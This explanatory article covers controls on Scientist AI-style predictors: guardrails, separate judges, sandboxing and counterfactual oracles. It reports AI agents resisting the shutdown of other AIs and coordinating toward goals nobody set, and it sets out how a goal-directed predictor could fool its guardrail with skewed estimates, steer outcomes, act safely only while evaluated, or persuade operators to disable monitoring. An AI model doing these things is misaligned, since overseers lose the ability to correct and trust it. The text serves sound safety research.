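# Monitoring and Restricted Deployment of Non-Agentic AI as a Safeguard Against Hidden Goals

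## Scientist-style predictors and the reason for controlling them

A predictor is an AI system that takes a question with its context and returns a probability, sometimes with an explanation. Given the results of a drug trial and asked whether the drug will shorten an illness, it might return 0.7. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world through tools. Some researchers regard predictors as a safer way to build very capable AI, since estimating a probability does not require wanting anything. A prominent example is Scientist AI, designed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit LawZero. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

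A Scientist AI should estimate what the evidence supports, regardless of what its answers would bring about. LawZero has published a mathematical argument that training can produce such a system, but its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as dependent on assumptions and not an absolute guarantee. Operators therefore have to plan for the possibility that the predictor is goal-directed, meaning that its answers depend on the outcomes they would bring about. Controls are measures outside the predictor that limit harm even if it is goal-directed.

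### From oracles to Scientist AI

The idea of confining an AI to answering questions is older than the current design. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an "Oracle AI" as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They considered various methods of controlling such a system and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle with goals could pursue them through the people who act on its answers.

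Bengio took up the problem in 2023, according to LawZero's launch statement. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) then proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and acknowledged that it resembles the earlier oracles. In June 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues presented the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe the older work as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas they want to train the AI inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. Their approach therefore relies mostly on training for safety, and how much containment still matters depends on how far one trusts that training.

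### How the design works

The 2025 proposal has two main parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the observed data, each a set of cause-and-effect statements, and gives each theory a weight. An inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y, and uses the weighted theories to return the probability of Y given X.

The weight of a theory is its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data. This is the theory's prior probability (its probability before the data) multiplied by the probability of the data if the theory is true, then rescaled so that the weights of all the theories add up to 1. Suppose a water pump has stopped, and the cause is either a tripped fuse, with prior probability 0.8, or a worn bearing, with prior probability 0.2. The pump made a grinding noise before it stopped, which happens with probability 0.1 if the cause is the fuse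 and 0.6 if it is the bearing. The products are 0.08 and 0.12, which rescale to posterior probabilities of 0.4 for the fuse and 0.6 for the bearing.

Suppose someone asks whether the restarted pump will stop again within a week, and the probability is 0.1 under the fuse theory and 0.7 under the bearing theory. The inference machine averages the two by their weights, 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7, and returns 0.46. Bengio and colleagues see a safety advantage in averaging. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, the averaged answer still reflects that risk, which a system that settled on a single theory might miss.

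No computer can list every theory about the world, so a neural network has to approximate the average over them. The 2025 proposal compares this with the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code while strong play takes a large network. A compact world model could likewise generate training data for a much larger inference network. With more computing power, the approximation should come closer to the true posterior, though the posterior itself can be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is bad. With finite computing power, some difference from the posterior remains, and both ordinary errors and hidden goals would have to be part of that difference.

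Arguments about predictors often refer to calibration. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives probability p happen in a share p of cases. For example, of 1,000 statements it rates at 0.1, about 100 should turn out to be true. Calibration is measured over the whole set of answers, so it tells us little about any one of them. If the predictor rated a single true statement at 0.1 when the evidence made it nearly certain, the expected number of true statements in that set would rise only from about 100 to about 101, and nobody would notice.

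Log-odds express a probability as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it does not. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while 0.01 has about −4.6 and 0.02 about −3.9. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore raises the log-odds by about 0.7, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises them by only 0.04. This scale suits safety decisions, where doubling a small risk matters more than slightly changing a probability near 0.5.

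The 2026 paper arranges these parts in a pipeline. Before training, software rewrites the raw text so that most sentences become records of who claimed what, and only direct measurements, executed computations and proofs count as facts. This step, called contextualization, is meant to let the predictor learn from human writing without adopting the writers' beliefs or aims. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat the sentence, while one trained on contextualized text would learn about the people who write it.

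Given a question, a component that proposes explanations can suggest intermediate statements, much like the steps in a proof sketch, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. Fornasiere and colleagues do not require the proposing component to be neutral. It may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the predictor assigns probabilities impartially, so the method relies heavily on the predictor.

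The scaffold is ordinary, inspectable code around the predictor that sends it queries and decides what happens to its answers. The scaffold can release an answer to the user or abstain, which means withholding the answer. Its guardrail is the rule that it must abstain when the predicted rise in the log-odds of a named harm is too large. The predictor is stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory between queries, so it has nowhere of its own to store a plan.

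### Three pillars of agency

The case for such a system rests on an analysis of what makes an agent dangerous. Bengio and colleagues name three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree.

- **Affordances** are the ways of acting on the world that are open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, because it favours winning. A classifier trained only to match the observed frequencies does not, though it gains a preference of sorts if its designers count one class double.
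- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge, reason with it and put it to use.

They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear, so removing any one would be enough to mitigate most kinds of loss of control. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent and have strong wishes but cannot move anything. A system with great intelligence and wide affordances but no goals would have no reason to push the world in any particular direction. The 2026 overview by Fornasiere and colleagues is more cautious, claiming only that removing one pillar "substantially reduces" the risks.

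Scientist AI keeps intelligence and constrains the other two pillars of agency. Bengio and colleagues justify constraining both as redundancy, even if removing one would be enough. Agency comes in degrees, so designers cannot be sure they have removed either pillar completely.

This redundancy is weaker than it looks, because both constraints depend on the training having worked. In the 2025 proposal, the affordances are small largely because the predictor has no freedom in choosing its output. Each well-posed query has one correct probability, and training pushes the output towards it. If training failed and the predictor picked up a goal, it could return any number between 0 and 1 and choose the wording of its explanations. For the limit on affordances to survive such a failure, somebody has to impose it from outside, through code and procedures that fix what an answer may contain, who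 sees it and what they may do with it.

### How goals could still arise

Bengio and colleagues worry about two stages in the training of current AI systems. Language models first learn to continue human text, and people write in pursuit of their goals, so a model may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards outputs for their effects, for instance on the people who rate them. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio gave the example of AI systems that acted against instructions to protect other AI systems from being shut down. Bengio finds this hard to explain by rewards and easy to explain by imitation. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. All of these systems were agents trained in the usual way, so the cases are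 evidence against the usual training and only indirect evidence about predictors.

Scientist AI is meant to keep hidden goals from arising through imitation or rewards, though other routes are harder to close. Contextualization addresses imitation. A rule called consequence invariance addresses rewards by forbidding any training signal that depends on the effects of the predictor's answers.

One risk is that a system that maximized its long-run accuracy would gain from making the world more predictable. Even without such an aim, a forecast can make itself true. A published prediction that a bank will fail may start the run that ruins it, while a reassuring one may keep the bank open. Both forecasts would be accurate if released, so the predictor could choose between them, and a hidden goal could influence that choice. The proposed remedy is to ask hypothetical questions, such as how likely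 the event would be if nobody ever saw the answer, and to leave any remaining choice to explicit rules in the scaffold. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

The training objective also doesn't determine how a predictor answers contradictory questions. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so every answer satisfies the objective equally well.

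A theory inside the world model might also contain a schemer, meaning that its explanation of the data includes a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a theory takes longer to write down, and that a theory's prior probability falls steeply with its length: ten extra bits divide it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Planning would also use computation that the network needs for its predictions. They rightly add that this threat needs more research, since the size of the penalty depends on how many extra bits an agenda takes.

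Finally, a goal could appear by accident during training, even though neither a randomly initialized network nor the ideal predictor at the end of training has coherent goals. The 2026 theorem addresses this intermediate period by bounding the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are rare among possible predictors and which training does not encourage. They also acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs that never appear in its verbal explanations.

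These arguments apply to a predictor trained from scratch on contextualized data. The short-term plan in 2025 was instead to fine-tune an existing frontier model, which has already gone through the imitation training that the full design avoids. The first predictors deployed may well be the ones with the least theoretical support. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that for the early, "scrappy" systems "probably the math doesn't apply", but expected them to be fine as guardrails.

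### Controls as a second leg

A safety argument can include several lines of argument, each meant to hold even if another fails. The claim that training produces no goals is one, and controls can provide a second. Control reasoning means assuming that the system works against its operators, then working out what it could still achieve with the outputs and access it has.

The second safeguard adds little protection if it fails for the same reason as the first. The guardrail has this weakness because it relies on the predictor's estimate of harm. If the predictor understates the harm its answer would do, the guardrail releases the answer. A limit on the length of answers, or a rule about who may read them, does not depend on that estimate.

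Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, call Scientist AI and outside controls complementary, and describe the combination as defence in depth. In their examples the predictor mostly supervises an agent, but the system being checked may also be a standalone model, so the same reasoning covers the predictor. This is in slight tension with Bengio's complaint to 80,000 Hours that patching and monitoring today's systems is a game of cat and mouse. However, that complaint is about agents, which have far more ways to act than a system that can only return a number and isn't connected to anything else.

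A user can easily use a predictor to choose actions by repeatedly asking which one would best achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding the results into the next query. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a way to turn Scientist AI into an agent, intentionally or by accident. Controls therefore have to cover the software and people around the predictor as well as its output. The 2026 formal argument does not cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, deliberate misuse or honest mistakes.

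Anyone who deploys a predictor under controls, or judges someone else's deployment, needs to ask what the controls guarantee if the predictor does pursue goals, up to what level of ability that guarantee holds, and how much the controls reduce the predictor's usefulness. The guarantee matters only if the attempt to build a predictor without goals has failed, but operators have to work with the restrictions, delays and withheld answers every day, even if that attempt succeeded.

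## Defining the harm the controls must prevent

Before choosing any controls, operators have to name the outcome they want to prevent and decide how much added risk of it they will accept. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call this outcome the harm event, H. The system's designers choose H, which is a statement that turns out either true or false. Lu and Bengio also leave this choice to humans, along with the risk thresholds and the decisions that need human approval.

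The 2026 paper gives several examples of what H might be. One is that the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for instance by persuading operators to disable monitoring. Another is that the system has caused money, computing power or political influence to concentrate in one actor's hands beyond a set limit. For a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, H might be severe harm to a given number of initially healthy users.

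Designers can write H in ordinary language, but a word like "meaningfully" has several readings. The predictor can average over them, just as it averages over theories. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a stricter rule that uses the highest harm probability from any theory in a set. If three theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and give harm probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2% and 5%, the average is 0.62%, while the strict rule uses 5%. The strict figure is a reliable upper bound only if the set includes the right theory, and using it makes the scaffold withhold more answers that are harmless.

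A narrow H avoids some of the ambiguity. For example, company records can show whether somebody switched off query logging this year without written approval from the safety board. However, a predictor that persuaded the staff to stop reading the logs would do similar damage without making H true. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that defining harm well enough to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI. They consider an imperfect H good enough because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. That is reasonable unless something is searching for gaps in H, which a goal-directed predictor might do. Operators therefore need to define several harm events and include some controls that work whatever the harm is.

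### Measuring the added risk

The guardrail compares the risk of H in two cases. In one, the scaffold releases the predictor's answer, and in the other it abstains. The added risk of a release is

Δ = (log-odds of H with release) − (log-odds of H with abstention),

and a negative difference counts as zero. The scaffold abstains if Δ is at least α, the threshold for a single release.

Bengio and colleagues treat the release as an intervention. The predictor has to estimate what would happen if the scaffold released this one answer and followed its usual rule on every other query. This differs from observing that the scaffold released the answer, which could be evidence about the world. For example, if the scaffold releases more answers in quiet periods, a predictor that took a release as a sign of a quiet period would judge the answer safer than it is.

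Suppose a company's engineers use a predictor, and H is the event that someone switches off query logging without approval within a year. The company sets α at 0.1. An engineer asks how likely it is that logging is slowing down the servers. The predictor estimates the risk of H at 1% if the scaffold abstains and 1.2% if it releases the answer. The log-odds are −4.595 and −4.411, so Δ is about 0.18, which is above α, and the scaffold abstains. If the risk with release were 1.05%, Δ would be about 0.05 and the scaffold would release the answer. At this α, a single release can raise a 1% risk to at most about 1.1%.

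Log-odds become infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so the designers also choose a small number ε and treat any probability below ε as ε and any above 1 − ε as 1 − ε. This can hide increases in risk. With ε at 0.001, a rise in probability from one in a million to one in two thousand gives a Δ of zero. Anyone judging a deployment should check that ε is far below the smallest risk that matters.

A second threshold, A_safe, limits how much risk the whole deployment may add compared with a policy of abstaining on every query. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe. Suppose the company sets A_safe at 0.5, and the risk of H would be 1% if the predictor never answered. The deployment may then raise the risk to about 1.6%. A predictor that raised it to 3% would add 1.12 to the log-odds and count as dangerous.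 Keeping every release below α doesn't guarantee that the deployment stays below A_safe, since many small increases can add up.

The guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates, but the definition of a dangerous predictor uses the exact posterior that training aims at. Nobody can compute that posterior, so operators cannot directly check whether their predictor is dangerous. The definition also excludes any hazard that leaves no trace in the training data, because the posterior would not reflect it.

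The definition also does not mention goals, so a predictor with no goals may be dangerous because of certain blind spots, and a goal-directed predictor with harmless aims may not be. Choosing A_safe is a value judgement. A lower limit permits less harm but makes more predictors count as dangerous, which makes it harder to argue that training will avoid them all.

### How answers can lead to harm

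A system that only answers questions can cause harm only through the software that processes its answers or the people who read them. A goal-directed predictor could do this by skewing its risk estimates, steering decisions, persuading its operators or proposing research with hidden effects.

Distorted risk estimates matter most where software acts on them automatically. Lu and Bengio describe an AI agent that proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and the surrounding software compares these estimates with fixed thresholds. If the true risk of a new weakness were 8% and the predictor returned 1%, the patch might go through without human review.

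A predictor can steer decisions even with accurate answers, because some forecasts influence what they predict. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one step at a time. The chance of an upward step equals the released forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor with the goal of moving the number to 20 can forecast 3/4 whenever the number is below 20 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Starting from 0, the number rises by an average of half a step per move and takes an average of 40 moves to reach 20. All the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so checking the predictor's accuracy would not reveal the steering.

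Bengio and colleagues use this example to explain a symmetry condition. A predictor that treated mirror-image futures alike could not steer the number to 20, because any pull towards 20 would come with an equal pull towards −20. It could still hold the number near 0, which is its own mirror image. The condition applies only to the training process, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make asymmetric errors. Operators therefore cannot assume that the predictor they deploy treats mirror-image futures alike.

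The operators who enforce the controls also read the predictor's answers, so a misleading explanation could convince them that a monitoring tool is faulty or that a restriction is no longer needed. The 2026 paper also considers a system that gives its evaluators false beliefs about its abilities or intentions, for instance by behaving safely whenever it is being evaluated. If this succeeded, the operators might relax the controls themselves, based on what looked like good evidence.

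A predictor's research proposals can cause harm long after it produces them. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that an untrusted AI agent might help design a supposedly safe superintelligence and insert undetectable back doors into its code. They offered Scientist AI as the trustworthy alternative, but if its predictor were goal-directed, people would have the same reason to distrust its designs. Their plan also uses the predictor to find informative experiments and screen out dangerous ones, so a goal-directed predictor could influence which experiments people consider and which they reject.

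A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might propose a plan that includes building an AI agent. This could happen without any hidden goal, but a reader could see that step and refuse it. A proposal is harder to control if its harmful effect is not apparent from the text. The 2025 paper acknowledges that asking for plans of action can reintroduce some of the risks of agents, even in a system not trained with rewards.

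### Honest errors and misuse

The same harms can come from unintended errors or from users with bad intentions, both of which the formal argument leaves out. Suppose a predictor gives a 2% chance that a dam will overflow, when the evidence supports 10%. If the predictor is just inaccurate, its errors on other dams are unrelated to who would gain from a flood. A goal-directed predictor could be accurate about nearly every dam and wrong only about the one whose flooding served its goal. In a case of misuse, the predictor might give a correct answer to a saboteur.

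A check that stops 99% of false answers when they are scattered at random could stop far fewer from a goal-directed predictor, which might be able to concentrate its false answers among those the check misses. Operators should therefore judge a control by the worst answer it could let through, as well as by its average performance.

The choice of H, the harm to be prevented, matters because the formal argument applies to harms that are very unlikely to happen by chance. It relies on the rarity of many coordinated errors. If a hospital defines H as a patient receiving a fatal dose, a single honest mistake could cause H, and the argument would offer little reassurance. The hospital would still need to prevent that harm through ordinary safeguards, such as a pharmacist's check. To prevent misuse, it would want to know who is asking and why.

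### The guardrail's dependence on the predictor

The guardrail looks most convincing against misuse, because the danger comes from the user and an honest predictor can recognize it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of success, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause a harm the designers have named. The scaffold abstains. If the risk without the answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7, far above any sensible threshold.

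If the predictor is goal-directed, the guardrail relies on the source of the danger to estimate the danger. Suppose the evidence in the logging example supports a rise in the risk of H from 1% to 3%. If the predictor reports 1.05% instead of 3%, Δ falls from 1.12 to 0.05 and the scaffold releases the answer. The predictor could also report the 3% accurately but give 2.9% as the risk if the scaffold abstained, which would make Δ about 0.03. Adjusting α does not solve this problem as long as both numbers come from the predictor, because the predictor can keep Δ below any threshold it has learned or can estimate.

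Bengio and colleagues reply that the false estimates would have to agree with one another and with some cover story, and that each would deviate from the training target. They require training to give at least a fixed share of its weight to questions about harm, so that errors on those questions carry a substantial penalty. If the predictor reasons through intermediate statements, the probabilities of those statements must also be consistent with one another, which makes a false conclusion harder to support.

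They return to the mental-health chatbot to give a sense of scale. Suppose severe harm required the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users, and only 1% of comparable predictors made any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence.

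The caveat is important because a hidden goal would make the errors correlated. If one predictor in a million had a goal that produced all 10,000 errors, at least one predictor in a million would make them. The figure of 10^−20,000 is therefore the probability of the errors without a common cause, and a hidden goal would be a common cause. The argument needs evidence that such goals are rare among the predictors training could produce.

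The penalty during training may also be small. If questions about harm carry 5% of the training weight, and the decisive ones carry one ten-thousandth of that, errors on the decisive questions affect only five millionths of the total weight. Some harms might also need only a few false estimates. A single flawed design for widely used software could do great damage if one group of reviewers accepted it.

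The reply supports the claim that training will not produce a predictor with harmful goals, but it does not show that the guardrail would limit the damage if that claim were wrong. The built-in guardrail therefore deserves little credit as a control against a goal-directed predictor.

### Using a separate judge

An operator could instead use a second model to assess whether releasing an answer would cause harm. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a second instance of Scientist AI could do this for the first. Running the same trained network twice would not help much, because the predictor is stateless and, in their design, identical queries return identical answers. The second copy would repeat any false estimate the first one made. To provide real protection, the second model needs separate training, ideally with different data and methods.

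In the logging example, a separately trained judge might put the risk at 3% with release and 1% with abstention. This gives a Δ of 1.12, compared with the predictor's 0.05. The scaffold could use the larger value and abstain, so the predictor could not get an answer released just by understating its risk. If the judge caught 90% of harmful answers, and the predictor could not tell which ones the judge would miss, about a tenth would still be released.

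This gain depends on the judge and the predictor failing in different cases. Two models trained on similar text may fail in the same cases, and a judge that learned from the predictor's estimates could repeat its errors. Lu and Bengio propose one or several independent supervisory models alongside conventional software checks and independent verifiers, but describe such controls as only "partially independent". Adding judges also adds false alarms. If each of two models wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, and their mistakes are independent, the scaffold withholds nearly 10% of those answers.

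No judge can be perfect for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof does not cover how often filters fail in practice, and some policies are easy to enforce exactly, such as a rule that an answer must be a whole percentage, which ordinary code can check. But nobody has an algorithm that decides whether a page of advice will raise the risk of H.

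### When withholding an answer is not safe

The guardrail compares releasing each answer with abstaining, on the assumption that abstaining is the cautious choice. This is reasonable if the scaffold can withhold an answer without causing harm, as when a historian asks about an old battle. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs a separate analysis if abstaining itself carries risk.

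Suppose a river authority asks whether a dam will overflow tonight, and the only harm event, H, is a loss of human oversight. Abstaining does not increase the risk of H, but it may leave a town without a warning. A goal-directed predictor could use the guardrail to suppress the warning. If releasing the answer would leave the risk of H at 1% but the predictor reported that it would rise to 2%, Δ would be 0.7 and the scaffold would abstain. Taking the larger of two estimates would not prevent this, because the predictor's exaggerated estimate would still be the one used.

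The formal definition would not classify this behaviour as dangerous. A predictor that led the guardrail to withhold every answer would have the same effect on H as constant abstention, so its added risk would be zero, whatever the consequences of withholding those answers.

Operators can deal with part of the problem by also naming harms that withholding an output could cause. If flood deaths were a second harm event, an honest estimate would show that releasing the flood warning lowers the risk of those deaths. A release might still reduce one risk while increasing another, and somebody would have to weigh the two.

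Operators also need to decide in advance what happens when the scaffold abstains. The 2025 proposal mentions falling back on a simpler AI with narrower limits or passing the question to a human. For the dam, the fallback could be the authority's existing flood model and an engineer on duty. The guardrail should then compare the risk of releasing the answer with the risk of relying on that fallback.

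## Removing actuators and restricting the form of answers

A guardrail that relies on a predictor's own risk estimates gives little protection if the predictor is goal-directed. Operators can add limits that ordinary code enforces regardless of those estimates. Isolation leaves the answer as the predictor's only way of affecting the world, and a fixed format restricts what the answer can contain.

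### Isolating the predictor

An actuator is anything a system can use to change the world outside it, such as a robot arm, an email account or permission to run code. A predictor needs none of these to return a probability. Its operators can therefore run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that controls which files, devices and programs a piece of software can reach. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) traces this control to two older security principles. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires, and complete mediation means checking every attempt at access. For a predictor, they suggest four rules:

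- The predictor has no network connection and no tools, such as web search or code execution. If a question depends on today's rainfall, the scaffold fetches the figure from a fixed source and adds it to the question.
- The predictor cannot change any files, including its own trained parameters, the query log and the software that monitors it.
- Its output goes only to the scaffold, which discards anything that does not fit the expected format.
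- No software carries out its answers automatically.

Closing off unwanted paths is an old problem in computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can pass information only to whoever called it. A company might run someone else's payroll software on its own staff records, for instance, and want to prevent the software from leaking them. Lampson noted that a program could save the data in a file for its owner to collect later, or encode the data in the bill for its services. It could also vary how heavily it uses the processor, so that another program on the same machine could read the pattern. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information, and warned that leaks would generally leave no sign.

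Lampson's remedy was to stop the program from keeping memory between calls and from calling any other program. A looser version lets it call other programs if they are trusted or confined too. Campbell's lecture slides, *The Confinement Problem*, describe total isolation as impractical. That is reasonable for ordinary software, which constantly relies on other programs, but a stateless predictor only has to turn a question into an answer. The scaffold can also hold each answer until a fixed time, so that no one can learn anything from how long the predictor took.

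Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, looked up the major sandboxing products in a public database of security flaws and found that every product they checked had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. They recommend combining several dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one does not compromise the whole system. They also point out that physically disconnecting a computer from the internet doesn't protect its monitoring software or hardware from tampering, and they worry that researchers may disable a security feature if it gets in the way of their work.

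Babcock and colleagues saw no reason to think that any existing barrier would hold against an intelligence greater than ours. They regarded containment as a way to test AI systems while people develop better safety methods. A predictor that cannot run code has far fewer ways to attack a sandbox than the systems they had in mind. The software that reads its output could still contain a bug, which is a good reason to keep the output format simple.

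The rule against automatic execution is the easiest to break by accident. It rules out a program that asks the predictor for a plan and carries it out, but it also rules out one that starts a pump whenever the predicted chance of flooding exceeds 20%, because the predictor can then switch the pump on or off. Lampson's condition on calls to other programs is useful here too. Any software that receives an answer should either have no actuators or be limited to actions whose worst result the operators could accept. A person should decide whether to take any action that could have a worse result.

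### What tests on AI agents can show

Developers can study how AI agents behave in a sandbox by counting how often the agents use files or passwords from outside it. A rate of 3% of test scenarios would be high for a boundary that has to hold every time. At that rate, an agent would have about a 95% chance of crossing the boundary at least once in 100 such scenarios, if the results were independent.

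A lower rate would not necessarily mean a stronger sandbox, because the rate measures how often the agent crossed the boundary, not how often it could have. The agent might also behave differently outside the test. Bengio and colleagues point to evidence that AI systems can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour in response.

Such tests cannot measure how often a predictor would try to escape, because they involve agents, which run code and pursue a task over many steps. A predictor returns one answer and stops, so it has nowhere to enter a stolen password.

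Tests on agents are still relevant to building predictors. An early predictor might be fine-tuned from the same kind of model that powers these agents, and could share that model's knowledge and habits. If its operators let it run code to improve its forecasts, it would be in much the same position as the agents in the tests. Leaving the tools out is safer than relying on a sandbox, since even a strong sandbox may have undiscovered flaws.

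### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Even a perfectly isolated predictor can influence the people who read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an arbitrarily intelligent oracle in a perfect box. They assumed that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that escaping would earn it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give such an answer.

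Their counterfactual oracle avoids this by separating the answers people read from the answers that earn a reward:

1. A user asks about something that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether anybody will see the answer.
3. In most cases people do see it, but only after the system has shut the oracle down with a reward of zero.
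4. In the remaining cases, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call erasures, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

If F is the quantity in question and o is the answer, the reward after an erasure could be −(F − o)². Its expected value is −(variance of F) − (mean of F − o)², where the mean and variance are for the case in which nobody reads the answer. The oracle cannot change either of them, because an unread answer has no influence on F, so it maximizes its expected reward by answering with the mean. An answer that persuaded people to release the oracle would earn nothing, since people read answers only when the reward is zero. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) notes that under this design, when the system has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability to do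 so.

The drawback is that the answers describe a world in which nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, the trained network predicts 6, but publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have been correct after publication. The network's error fell to zero for unread answers but not for published ones.

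The design also has practical drawbacks. The automatic system can only score an answer against a measured outcome, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after the answer is erased. Users also lose the erased answers, and cannot simply ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict that they would. Its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. If one answer in 100 is erased, producing 500 scored answers would take 50,000 questions.

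A more basic problem is that the safety argument assumes the oracle cares only about its reward. A predictor with a hidden goal could write its answers to serve that goal in the 99% of cases in which people read them, and accept a lower score in the rest. The erasures would then work only as a random audit. They could reveal a habit of giving false answers, but a single decisive false answer would have a 99% chance of being read.

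### Asking what would happen without the answer

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed hypothetical questions for Scientist AI that adapt the counterfactual oracle without erasing any answers. The predictor answers as if someone would delete its answer immediately. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) had already described an oracle whose erasures happen only in the imagined world it uses for planning. This lets users read every answer and removes the need for an automatic scoring system. However, nobody can check the answers directly, because the world they describe never occurs once someone has read them.

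This kind of question works well for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted outcome. For example, a town council wants to know how likely flood deaths are if it does nothing. An answer of 8% is useful even though the council will respond by evacuating the riverside, which makes deaths much less likely.

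Assuming that nobody will read the answer works less well for other questions. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the assumption is false as soon as somebody reads the answer. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer then describes what would have happened had nobody read it, rather than what will happen. Heitzig adds that people consult an oracle because they want its answers to influence them, so removing the influence is the wrong aim. The objection is strongest for published forecasts about markets, elections or banks. It is weak when only two analysts see a forecast and neither acts on it, because the outcome is then nearly the same as if nobody had read it.

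### Predictions that make themselves true

Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the chance of the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper reports a probability p, the actual probability becomes

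p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that each is still correct after publication, but 60% is unstable. If the newspaper reported 70%, the actual chance would become about 72%, and repeatedly updating the report to match would take it up to 90%. Starting from 30%, the updates would take it down to 10%.

A predictor that can choose between the two stable reports could determine whether the bank is likely to survive. Asking it what would happen without a report avoids that choice, but the answer becomes wrong once published. For example, if the chance of a run would be 25% if the newspaper published nothing, publishing that figure would reduce the chance to about 20%.

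In 2026, Bengio and colleagues took a different approach from their earlier proposal. As in the guardrail's calculation, the predictor treats the release of an answer as an intervention. Each possible report then has one correct estimate, and the scaffold looks for a report that matches the estimate made on the assumption that it is released. If several match, the scaffold has to choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to prefer the report with the lower predicted risk of harm. If the harm is a bank failure, that would be the report of 10%. If no report matches, the scaffold can use the closest one.

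This is a clear improvement because it moves the choice from a neural network into code that people can read. It also makes the operators openly responsible for influencing depositors. But the scaffold still depends on the predictor's estimates of how readers would react to each report. A predictor with the goal of making the bank fail could skew these estimates so that every report below 90% appears to make a run more likely than reported. Only 90% would then appear self-consistent, and the scaffold would publish it. The actual chance of a run would become 90%, so the outcome would seem to confirm the forecast, and nobody would learn what would have happened after a report of 10%.

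Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the oracle report a range. The oracle starts from the chance with no report, updates it repeatedly until it settles at a stable value, and reports everything between the two. This works if higher reports lead to higher chances and a reported range never provokes a stronger reaction than the numbers within it. For the bank, the updates run from 25% down to 10%, so the oracle reports 10% to 25%. Another version of the rule treats all self-consistent reports alike, but it would give a range of 10% to 90%, from which depositors would learn very little.

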